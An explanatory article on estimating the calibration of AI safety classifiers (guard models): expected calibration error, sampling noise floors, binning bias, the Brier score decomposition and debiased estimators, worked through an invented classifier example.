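# How many labeled examples a trustworthy calibration estimate for a safety classifier needs

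## What it means for a safety classifier's scores to be calibrated

A safety classifier is a model that reads a message to an AI system, or the system's reply, and scores it for harm. Operators use these scores to block text, to send it to human reviewers, or to keep count of what users are doing. Many recent safety classifiers are guard models, which are built on language models. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, but it can be read as a probability of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the messages that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.3 are harmful. Checking calibration requires messages that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and the number needed depends on which claim about the scores is being tested.

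### Where the score comes from

In the typical arrangement described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a guard model receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and the first token it outputs (a token is a word or piece of a word) is either "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it outputs one, so the classifier's score comes from the probability on that first token. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the probabilities of the label tokens and rescales them to sum to one. If "unsafe" has probability 0.06 and "safe" has 0.24, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.24) = 0.2.

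The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, use "Yes" and "No" tokens and add two adjustable constants:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Here LL is the log of the token's probability. With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings in the team's evaluation, the formula reduces to the simple rescaling. Raising the temperature T to 2 changes the 0.2 above to 0.33, and keeping T at 1 but setting α to 0.1 changes it to 0.32. The model's token probabilities are the same in all three cases, so at most one of these scores can be the right probability, and only labeled data can show which one, if any, is right.

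Some classifiers produce scores that are further from probabilities. *FlexGuard* (2026) instructs its model to write a numeric risk score as text. Microsoft's Azure content safety service, as Inan and colleagues describe it, returns a severity level from 0 to 6. Even when each harm category has its own probability, the overall score is usually the highest of them, which tends to be too low. For example, a message with a 0.3 chance of being hateful and a 0.3 chance of being violent has between a 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of being at least one of the two.

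### Calibration and the population it refers to

Write S for the score and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for a harmful message. A labeled example that is harmful is an event, and the share of harmful messages in the population that a claim is about is the prevalence. By the standard definition, which Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, set out in their survey, a binary classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

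P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

The true calibration error is the average gap between the score S and the true probability P(Y = 1 | S) over the whole population, E|P(Y = 1 | S) − S|. Some papers, including *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), square the gaps before averaging, but the plain average is more common for safety classifiers.

A safety classifier can be calibrated on one population of messages and miscalibrated on another. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text, then converts the comparison into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. Suppose such a model gives a message a 0.9 probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If the comparison is sound but only 1% of real traffic is harmful, the correct odds are 9 × (1/99),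 or about 1 to 11, and the correct probability is about 8%. Training data can also make scores too high. Nearly half of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected were harmful, a far higher share than most operators would expect in ordinary use.

### The running example

The calculations from here on use an invented classifier that can give only five scores, applied to traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful. It is calibrated by construction, so exactly one in a thousand messages with a score of 0.001 is harmful, and so on up to 90% of those with a score of 0.9. A faulty version gives the same scores to the same shares of traffic, but only 25% of messages with a score of 0.5 and 45% of those with a score of 0.9 are harmful, half the calibrated rates.

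| Score | Share of traffic | Messages per million | Harmful per million | Harmful per million, faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 900,000 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 60,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.875% | 8,750 | 4,375 | 2,187.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.125% | 1,250 | 1,125 | 562.5 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 7,250 |

The true calibration error of the faulty version is 0.00875 × 0.25 + 0.00125 × 0.45 = 0.00275, or 0.275%. (Its prevalence is also lower, at 0.725%.) The error is this small, even though the classifier's alarms (scores of 0.5 and 0.9) are right only half as often as stated, because 99% of traffic gets one of the three low scores, which are still calibrated. At a prevalence of 1%, even a classifier that gave every message a score of 0 would have a true calibration error of only 1%.

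### What depends on the score being a probability

The benefit of calibration is clearest when an operator sets a threshold for blocking messages. Suppose that blocking a harmless message incurs a loss of A and letting a harmful one through incurs a loss of B. If the scores are calibrated, blocking a message with score s has an expected loss of (1 − s)A and passing it has an expected loss of sB, so blocking is better once s exceeds A / (A + B). Silva Filho and colleagues give this rule and point out that when the losses change, the operator can just move the threshold, but with a poorly calibrated classifier they have to search for a new one on data. Some guards return only a verdict. *ShieldGemma* gives a similar reason for returning probabilities instead, which is that different products need different thresholds.

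If missing a harmful message is twice as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1/3, and the operator of the running example should block every message that scores 0.5. In the faulty version this is a mistake, because blocking one of those messages causes an average loss of 0.75, counting a wrongful block as 1, while passing it causes an average loss of only 0.5. The operator makes this mistake 8,750 times per million messages.

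Estimates of how much harm gets through also depend on calibration, because the expected number of harmful messages in a group equals the sum of the group's scores only if the scores are calibrated. If the operator blocks at 0.5 and above, the scores imply that, per million messages, 5,500 of the 10,000 blocked are harmful and 4,500 harmful ones get through, so the filter catches 55% of the harm. The faulty version's scores also give 55%, but the filter really catches 2,750 of 7,250 harmful messages, or 38%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) uses scores in this way to estimate the weekly prevalence of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube from Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. It treats the choice of which comments to label, and the assumption about what stays stable between datasets, as central parts of the method.

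A human review queue doesn't always need calibrated scores. If reviewers take the messages the classifier is least sure about, only the order of the scores matters. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark of content moderators, illustrates this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one constant. This can improve calibration considerably without changing the review queue. Calibration matters when a team has to staff the queue or promise results from it. A team that reviews messages scored 0.5 would expect half of them to be harmful, but with a miscalibrated classifier it might find that only a quarter are.

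### Expected calibration error, worked by hand

The running example has five scores, so anyone with enough labels could check each score separately. Real classifiers usually give a continuous range of scores, and hardly any two messages share one. Kumar and colleagues note that estimating the true harm rate at each score is then impossible without assuming that the rate changes smoothly. The usual way round this is to sort examples into bins of similar score. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

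ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |ȳₘ − s̄ₘ|,

where the sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of examples in bin m, N is the total, ȳₘ is the fraction of the bin that is harmful and s̄ₘ is the bin's mean score. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) defines it this way with ten bins. The bins may be equal-width, covering equal ranges of score, or equal-mass, holding equal numbers of examples. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer the name "estimated calibration error", with some justice, since the number comes from a sample and its expected value in a small sample can be well above the truth.

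Take 100 labeled messages in three bins.

| Bin | Messages | Mean score | Harmful | Harmful fraction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| High | 10 | 0.90 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08. In a sample of 100 messages, the predicted numbers of harmful messages in the three bins, based on the scores, are 3, 15 and 9, and the labeled numbers are 6, 12 and 7. The differences are 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 8 in 100, the same 0.08.

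Merging the low and middle bins gives one bin of 90 messages with a mean score of 0.20, of which 18, or 20%, are harmful. The merged bin's gap is zero because underestimates in one part of it cancel overestimates in another. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.02, although no score or label has changed. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, for whole populations, binning can lower the calibration error but never raise it. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning scheme.

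### Harm probability and confidence in the verdict

So far, calibration has referred to the probability that a message is harmful. Many guard model papers instead apply the term to confidence, the probability of the label the classifier predicts. That label is "harmful" if the score is at least 0.5 and "safe" otherwise, so a score of 0.1 becomes a "safe" label with confidence 0.9. The ECE then compares confidence with accuracy, the fraction of predicted labels that are correct. Liu and colleagues and Hu both define ECE this way, so Hu's reliability diagrams (plots of observed frequency against stated probability) start at 0.5. Lek and colleagues compute ECE from confidence but compute the Brier score, a mean squared error, from the probability of harm.

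A classifier with calibrated harm probabilities always has calibrated confidence as well, but calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee calibrated harm probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give a counterexample about diagnosing diseases that carries over to two classes. Suppose half of all messages score 0.4 and none of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.6 and 20% of them are harmful. Every verdict then has confidence 0.6. The "safe" verdicts are always right and the "harmful" verdicts are right 20% of the time, so overall accuracy is 60%. Confidence matches accuracy and the confidence ECE is zero, yet the harm probability is 0.4 too high for every message. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the two notions as equivalent for binary classification, which overstates the connection. Later in their survey, they observe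 that the two versions of ECE differ even on two-class problems.

Pooling hides more of the error when harm is rare. In the faulty running example, messages with a score of 0.9 are harmful 45% of the time, a gap of 45 percentage points. The confidence scale groups them with the messages scored 0.1, which are 24 times as numerous and correctly judged safe 90% of the time. The combined accuracy is 88.2% against a confidence of 90%, so the measured gap is only 1.8 points.

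Hu reports the confidence ECE separately for harmful and benign items, which exposes lopsided errors. But a high value for either group does not necessarily indicate miscalibration. The running example is calibrated by construction, yet the same calculation on its harmful messages gives about 63%. That figure reflects missed harm, mostly because 45% of those messages score 0.1 or lower and get a confident "safe". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises checking the axis labels of any reliability diagram before reading it, which is the safest approach for a binary classifier. Thresholds and estimates of harm require the probability of harm to be right, so from here on "calibration" without further qualification refers to that probability.

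### Calibrated and useless

A classifier that gives every message in the running example's traffic a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of those messages are harmful. It is also useless, because it cannot distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. Accuracy barely reflects this flaw. At a threshold of 0.5, the constant classifier is right 99.0% of the time, while the running example's classifier, which catches more than half of the harmful messages, is right 99.1% of the time.

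A classifier can also be badly calibrated even though it classifies every message correctly. If it scores every harmful message 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly, but the true calibration error is 0.4. Real guards show milder mismatches between calibration and accuracy. In Hu's benchmark, the ranked model with the lowest ECE missed 54% of the harmful items. Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting ECE alongside a measure such as the Brier score, which penalizes both miscalibration and failure to separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

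## Why expected calibration error misleads on small samples

Two errors affect the ECE of a small labeled set in opposite directions. Chance differences between scores and labels raise it, even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Overestimates and underestimates that fall into the same bin cancel out, which lowers it. Adding bins reduces the second error but increases the first, so no choice of bins removes both.

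### The noise floor

Suppose ten messages all score 0.5 and the score is exactly right. We would expect five to be harmful, but exactly five are harmful only about a quarter of the time. On average, the harmful fraction misses 0.5 by 12 percentage points. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so misses in either direction count as error and can't offset each other across bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) reports that most of the 82 metrics it covers are zero in theory for a calibrated classifier but may not be on finite data.

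The size of the effect follows from basic statistics. In a bin with n labels and a true harm rate of p, the harmful fraction has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the fraction is roughly normally distributed, its average distance from p is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation:

average gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)).

Now divide N labels among M equal-mass bins, so that n = N/M. A perfectly calibrated classifier will have an average ECE of

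noise floor ≈ √(2M / (πN)) × average of √(p(1 − p)),

where the average is over the bins. The term "noise floor" appears in Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, who prove that a binned error of this kind never shrinks to zero if the bins keep getting narrower while the number of labels in each stays bounded.

√(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, and it averages 0.39 when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The floor below assumes an average of 0.4 and the common choice of 15 bins.

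| Labels | Labels per bin | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 13 | 8.7% |
| 500 | 33 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 333 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 667 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 6,667 | 0.4% |

An ECE of 4% from 1,000 labels is about what a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same scores would get from sampling noise alone. Halving this error takes four times as many labels or a quarter as many bins.

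If the bins hold different shares wₘ of the labels, the floor becomes √(2/(πN)) × Σ √(wₘpₘ(1 − pₘ)). In the earlier worked example, 100 messages in three bins had an ECE of 8%. By this formula, a calibrated classifier with the same scores would have an ECE of 4.3% on average, so more than half of the measured error could easily be noise.

The upward bias is greatest for classifiers that are already well calibrated, so subtracting the floor from every ECE would overcorrect the others. If a bin's true gap is 20 points and the noise is around 5, chance makes the measured gap larger about as often as it makes it smaller, and the average is right. The debiased estimate in the next section takes this into account, but no correction can remove the bias at every prevalence, however many labels there are. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a classifier that scores every message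 0.5. The classifier's true calibration error is |θ − 0.5|, where θ is the prevalence, and this function has a sharp corner at θ = 0.5. The expected value of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in θ, which is smooth, so it can't equal |θ − 0.5| at every prevalence.

The normal approximation behind the formula works well even in small bins if p is moderate. With seven labels and p = 0.5, it is within 4% of the exact answer. It fails when a bin is expected to contain fewer than about one harmful message. The number found can then be below the expected number only if it is zero, so the exact average gap is 2p(1 − p)ⁿ. For 67 messages with a score of 0.001, the approximation gives 0.31% and the exact formula gives 0.19%. The same problem arises for scores near 1, where harmless messages are rare.

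A calibrated classifier's expected error stays above zero even when the gaps are squared. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate that, with evenly spread scores, K equal-width bins and n labels, the expected squared error is K/(6n), apart from a small correction for empty bins. For 15 bins and 1,000 labels, this is 0.0025, whose square root is 5%.

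### Cancellation inside bins

Kumar and colleagues show that binning never raises the calibration error of a whole population, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. ECE averages the gaps within each bin before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. They also prove that for any set of bins and any model with a continuous, one-to-one score, there is a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

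In one such population, every message scores very close to 0.5, and no two scores are alike. Half of the scores occur only with harmful messages and the other half only with harmless ones, in a fine alternating pattern. Every score is then wrong by about 0.5, but half of the messages in the bin are harmful, which matches the bin's mean score.

More labels wouldn't necessarily reveal this. In a second population with the same scores, every message might have an even chance of being harmful, and the classifier would then be perfectly calibrated. If the pattern is fine enough and no score occurs twice in the sample, the labels look like coin flips in both populations. The true squared errors are 0.25 and 0, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.125, on average, for one of them. Chatterjee and Barber give a general version of this limit, adapted from earlier work, which doesn't shrink as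 the sample grows. Anyone estimating calibration error therefore has to assume that the harm rate changes smoothly with the score. That assumption is reasonable for most classifiers, but the labels alone can't confirm it.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for cancellation in real models. They used VGG16, an image classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet images. They adjusted its confidence on 20,000 of them by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. They then used 5,000 images to choose equal-mass bins and the other 25,000 to measure the error. The measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

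Using more bins can raise the measured calibration error even when a classifier is calibrated, because each bin then holds fewer labels and its estimate is noisier. On the root-mean-square scale that Kumar and colleagues use, a calibrated classifier with 25,000 labels and an average p(1 − p) of 0.16 would show an error of about 0.010 with 15 bins and 0.025 with 100, unless the estimate corrected for noise. With 1,000 labels, the errors would be about 0.05 and 0.13. An ECE that grows with the number of bins is therefore weak evidence of hidden miscalibration unless the sample is large.

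### Measuring the bias by simulation

Neither bias is visible in a single real dataset, because nobody knows the true calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulated data instead. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, one for the distribution of confidence and another for the accuracy at each level of confidence. They treated the fitted curves as the truth, which let them calculate the true calibration error, draw artificial samples of any size, and see how far the ECE was off on average. Their scores are confidences in the predicted label, and they take the root mean square of the gaps, so their percentages differ somewhat from those in the table above.

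For a perfectly calibrated simulated model, the ECE with 15 equal-width bins was consistently large across a million samples of 200 examples each. In further simulations at the same sample size, an average ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. With 5,000 examples, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by 2%. This agrees with Chatterjee and Barber's formula, which gives 2.2% for 5,000 labels and 11% for 200.

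Small samples also made miscalibration hard to detect. With evenly spread scores and a 5% false alarm rate, Roelofs and colleagues needed over 10,000 examples to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500 examples, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

Equal-mass bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins. Roelofs and colleagues attribute this to image classifiers usually being very confident, so equal-width binning puts most examples in the top bin and leaves few in the others.

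This advice doesn't transfer directly to safety classifiers, whose scores are mostly near 0 while the important decisions concern the few messages near 1. In the running example, only 1% of traffic scores 0.5 or 0.9. With 15 equal-mass bins, all of those messages share the top bin with every message scored 0.1 and some scored 0.01. Suppose the faulty version's missing harmful messages, 2,750 per million, are among those scored 0.1, so that 19% of that group is harmful instead of 10%. The true calibration error doubles to 0.55%, but the shortfall and the excess cancel because they are in the same bin, so the 15-bin ECE for the whole population is zero. Separating the messages scored 0.5 or 0.9 from the rest would take about 100 equal-mass bins, and in a sample of 1,000 the top bin would then hold only ten labels.

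Roelofs and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number before that happened. A sensible classifier should be right more often when it is more confident, so a dip in the frequencies suggests that the bins have become too small. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this rule for all its calibration measurements.

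To see whether the new rule leads to better decisions than the standard ECE, they used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten image classifiers. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error. The new rule led to the correct choice in 7 of 10 cases and the standard ECE in 3. The new rule was also correct in those three cases, so there were only four cases in which exactly one measure was correct. If the two measures were equally good, all four would favor the same measure one time in eight, so the result is only suggestive.

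The rule can also choose too many bins for a good classifier. It did so when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated and four bins or fewer would have been best. When harm is rare, one harmful message among the lowest scores can also create a dip and stop the search early. A random sample of 1,000 messages from the running example contains, on average, 0.9 harmful messages with a score of 0.001.

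### How many bins to use

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, work out how the best number of bins depends on the sample size. For B equal-width bins and n labels, they show that the average difference between the ECE and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term limits the loss from cancellation, and the second limits the effect of noise. L is the steepest slope that the true harm rate can have as a function of the score, so the bound depends on a kind of smoothness that we can't verify from labels. The best B is proportional to the cube root of n, and the total bias then shrinks only as fast as 1/n^(1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels. With a fixed number of bins, it takes four times as many to halve the noise floor.

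The formula is more useful for showing how the number of bins should grow with the number of labels than for choosing a specific number. With L = 1 and 1,000 labels, the bound is lowest at about 23 bins, where it guarantees only that the average difference between ECE and the true error is below 0.27. That is far too loose for judging a classifier whose ECE is 0.04. Futami and Fujisawa also note that ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average, because noise raises ECE while cancellation within bins lowers it.

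Chatterjee and Barber compared four rules for choosing the number of bins: 10, √n, n^(1/3) and n/20. They tested them on simulated data and on four pretrained models that judge whether product reviews are positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. No rule was reliable in every test. Ten bins worked for only two of the four review models and missed rapid changes in the simulated harm rates. The n/20 rule overestimated the error at every sample size. This is expected because the rule always leaves about 20 labels in each bin, so the squared noise floor for evenly spread scores stays at 1/120, equivalent to an error of 9%. The √n and n^(1/3) rules did better as samples grew, but needed many more labels when the harm rate was irregular.

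The best number of bins also depends on how small an error the analyst wants to detect. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, studies the same trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities rather than yes-or-no labels. In one example, the miscalibration swings up and down 50 times across the scale. Fifty bins would each contain one full swing and show no error. With 5,000 samples, a test can use up to 303 bins before noise pushes the combined rate of false alarms and misses above 10%. But this maximum is proportional to the fourth power of the error, so an analyst looking for an error half as large could use only about 19 bins, which are too few to reveal swings this fast.

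Bin edges also cause trouble when scores cluster on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice benchmark differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated confidences such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in the edges moved many answers to a different bin at once. A guard model that writes its risk score as text could have the same problem. The running example also has it, since 0.1 and 0.5 lie exactly on the edges of ten equal-width bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that such an arbitrary choice lets analysts fudge their results, intentionally or not.

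Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, a recent method, does not use bins in the usual sense. It sorts the examples by score, subtracts each score from its label, and averages the products of neighboring differences. If the scores are right, the products average zero. The method never overestimates the squared calibration error on average, but its estimates are noisy. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores and 1,000 labels, their results imply a standard deviation of about 0.006, more than twice the 0.0025 bias from using 15 bins.

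The other method, Berta and colleagues' V-ECE, fits a recalibration curve to four fifths of the labels. It uses the curve only to decide whether each score in the remaining fifth is too high or too low. It then averages the differences between labels and scores, counting a difference as positive if it is in the direction the curve indicates and negative if it is not. It repeats this for each fifth. A wrong direction can only lower the expected result, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true error.

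Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 binary classifiers for tabular data, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 examples. They used artificial labels so that they knew the true error, which had a median of 1.2%. Most of the methods that fit and measure on the same labels overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of samples, while V-ECE and its variants did so in 13% to 34%. Even so, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy. A simple binned estimate is therefore a reasonable choice with a thousand or more labels and common outcomes, if its author also reports the bins and the noise floor they imply.

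### The floor in the running example

In the running example, each of the five scores can have its own bin, so errors cannot cancel within a bin and only noise remains. The table shows how much each score adds to the floor in a random sample of 1,000 messages, next to its share of the faulty version's true error.

| Score | Expected labels | Contribution to noise floor | Contribution to true error, faulty version |
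|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 900 | 0.076% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.061% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.131% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.75 | 0.118% | 0.219% |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.027% | 0.056% |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.413% | 0.275% |

The approximation is accurate here even though two of the bins are tiny, and an exact calculation gives a total of about 0.40%. So the calibrated classifier, whose true calibration error is zero, will on average show an ECE larger than the faulty version's true calibration error.

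The faulty classifier's ECE would average roughly 0.55%. But chance shifts the ECE by about 0.16 percentage points from one sample to the next for the calibrated classifier and 0.20 for the faulty one, so a result of 0.5% would be unsurprising for either. The floor falls to 0.275% at about 2,300 labels and to 0.0275% at about 226,000.

Random sampling makes this worse because only about 10 of the 1,000 labels go to messages that score 0.5 or 0.9, where the two versions differ. About two thirds of the floor comes from the three low scores, which are correct in both versions.

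## The Brier score decomposition and the debiased estimate

ECE averages absolute gaps, and the amount that chance adds to an absolute gap depends on the true gap, which is unknown. Squaring the gaps avoids this problem because chance then adds the same expected amount to a bin whatever its true gap, and an analyst can estimate that amount and subtract it. The method comes from weather forecasting, where the squared calibration error is one part of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality.

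### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A message scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is harmful and 0.81 if it is not. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains that the expected Brier score is lowest only when every score equals the true probability, so exaggerating or hedging the scores can't improve it.

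To split the score into parts, take all the messages with score s, and let p be the fraction of them that are harmful. Their expected squared difference is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which multiplies out to s² − 2ps + p. As the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows, adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the squared calibration gap. The second part remains even when the score is exactly right, because the label is still uncertain. Now average over all scores, where score sₘ has a share wₘ of the messages and a harm rate pₘ, and write p̄ for the prevalence. The average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the variance of the harm rates, so

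Brier score = Σ wₘ(sₘ − pₘ)² − Σ wₘ(pₘ − p̄)² + p̄(1 − p̄).

Murphy introduced this split in 1973 and called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite its name. Resolution measures how much the harm rate varies from one score to another, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the prevalence.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive version, which compares three sets of scores on the same labels: the original scores, the harmful fraction observed at each score, and the overall harmful fraction assigned to every message. Reliability is how much the Brier score falls when the observed fractions replace the original scores. Resolution is how much it falls when the observed fractions replace the overall fraction, and uncertainty is the Brier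 score of the overall fraction.

For the running example, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Calibrated version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Resolution | 0.0034 | 0.0011 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0072 |
| Brier score | 0.0065 | 0.0069 |

The faulty version's reliability of 0.0008 comes entirely from its alarms (0.00875 × 0.25² + 0.00125 × 0.45²). The square root is 2.8%, about ten times the true calibration error of 0.275%, because squaring gives more weight to the few messages with large gaps.

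If an analyst bins continuous scores, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert points out that they instead describe a classifier that gives every message its bin's mean score.

### Why a low Brier score says little when harm is rare

A Brier score should be compared with its uncertainty term, because when prevalence is low, a classifier that gives every message the same low score also gets a low Brier score. At a prevalence of 1%, scoring every message 0 gets 0.01, and scoring every message 0.01 gets 0.0099. A Brier score of 0.0069 is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the 0.25 of a classifier that scores every message 0.5. The calibrated version's Brier score is 34% below its uncertainty term, but the faulty version's is only 3.5% below. The faulty version is barely better than a constant, which can't be seen from its Brier score alone.

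Comparing Brier scores between datasets is even less informative. If the faulty version's scores were corrected to match the true harm rates, its Brier score would be 0.0061, lower than the calibrated version's 0.0065, even though its resolution is less than a third as high. Its score would be lower only because its traffic contains less harm. Hoessly found the same effect in simulations. A model of osteoporosis, which affected 7% of people in the data, had a median Brier score of 0.064 after 0.1 was added to every correct probability. A model of smoking with exactly correct probabilities scored 0.168.

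This is because the Brier score responds more to the underlying risk than to moderate errors in estimating it. By Hoessly's formulas, predicting 0.2 for a message whose true probability is 0.1 raises the expected Brier score by 0.01. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the prediction matches it exactly in both cases, the expected Brier score rises by 0.07.

Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which can be a problem for safety. One of Hoessly's examples, taken from earlier work, is an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125. If the event is a message being harmful, a classifier that rules out harm completely therefore scores better than one that overstates the risk as 25%.

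Sampling noise also hides the difference between the two versions. With 1,000 random labels, the calibrated version's Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.0020, more than four times the 0.00045 difference between its score and the faulty version's. Estimating the reliability term separately removes much of this noise, but that estimate is itself biased.

### How small samples distort the terms

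The simplest way to estimate reliability is to use the observed harmful fraction ȳₘ as if it were the true harm rate pₘ. This is the plug-in estimate. In a bin with nₘ labels, chance errors in ȳₘ average zero and have a variance of pₘ(1 − pₘ)/nₘ, so the expected squared gap is

(pₘ − sₘ)² + pₘ(1 − pₘ)/nₘ.

The bin's weight in the sum is nₘ/N, so nₘ cancels out of the second part. Adding up the bins gives

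bias of reliability = Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ) / N.

This sum has no weights, so a rare score can add as much bias as a common one. In the running example with 1,000 labels, the calibrated version's bias is (0.001 + 0.010 + 0.090 + 0.250 + 0.090)/1,000, or about 0.0004. More than three quarters of it comes from the two alarm scores, which make up 1% of traffic. The bias for the faulty version is about 0.0005, so its plug-in estimate averages 0.0013 instead of the true 0.0008. (Both biases are slightly smaller than the formula gives, because some samples contain no messages scored 0.9.)

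The other terms are biased too. The plug-in estimate of uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), is too low by p̄(1 − p̄)/N on average. The Brier score itself is a plain average over labels and has no bias, so the errors in the three terms must cancel. It follows that

bias of resolution = [Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ) − p̄(1 − p̄)] / N.

This is 0.0004 in the running example, where small samples make the classifier look both worse calibrated and better at separating harmful messages from harmless ones. Ferro and Fricker (2012) note in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that resolution can also be underestimated. This happens when a classifier separates the two groups perfectly, because every pₘ is then 0 or 1 and only the negative part of the formula is left.

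Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) points out that the plug-in terms therefore overstate what recalibration can achieve. Suppose a team takes 1,000 labels from the calibrated running example and replaces each score with the observed harmful fraction. On those same labels, the Brier score falls from 0.0065 to 0.0061 on average, even though the original scores were already perfectly calibrated. On new messages, the replacements would do worse than the original scores.

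The problem is worst when every message has its own bin. The observed fraction in each bin is then the message's label, so the "recalibrated" classifier has a Brier score of zero. The plug-in reliability equals the Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty, however good or bad the classifier is.

### Subtracting the bias

The correction estimates pₘ(1 − pₘ) in each bin and subtracts the total, divided by N. If h of a bin's n labels are harmful, then

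h(n − h) / (n(n − 1))

is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). The n − 1 makes up for the tendency of a small sample to understate its own variance. The result is the debiased estimate, which Kumar and colleagues credit to both Bröcker and Ferro and Fricker.

The table applies it to the 100 labeled messages whose ECE was 8%.

| Bin | Labels | Harmful | Share × squared gap | h(n − h) / (n(n − 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
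| Low | 60 | 6 | 0.0015 | 0.092 |
| Middle | 30 | 12 | 0.0030 | 0.248 |
| High | 10 | 7 | 0.0040 | 0.233 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 0.0085 | 0.573 |

Subtracting the correction of 0.573/100 = 0.0057 from the plug-in reliability of 0.0085 leaves 0.0028. The estimated root-mean-square calibration error falls from 9.2% to 5.3%.

Ferro and Fricker's method also corrects the other two terms. It multiplies uncertainty by N/(N − 1), raising it from 0.1875 to 0.1894. It lowers resolution from 0.0405 to 0.0367 by subtracting the same 0.0057 it subtracts from reliability and adding the 0.0019 it adds to uncertainty. The correction only redistributes the score among the terms, which still combine to 0.1555.

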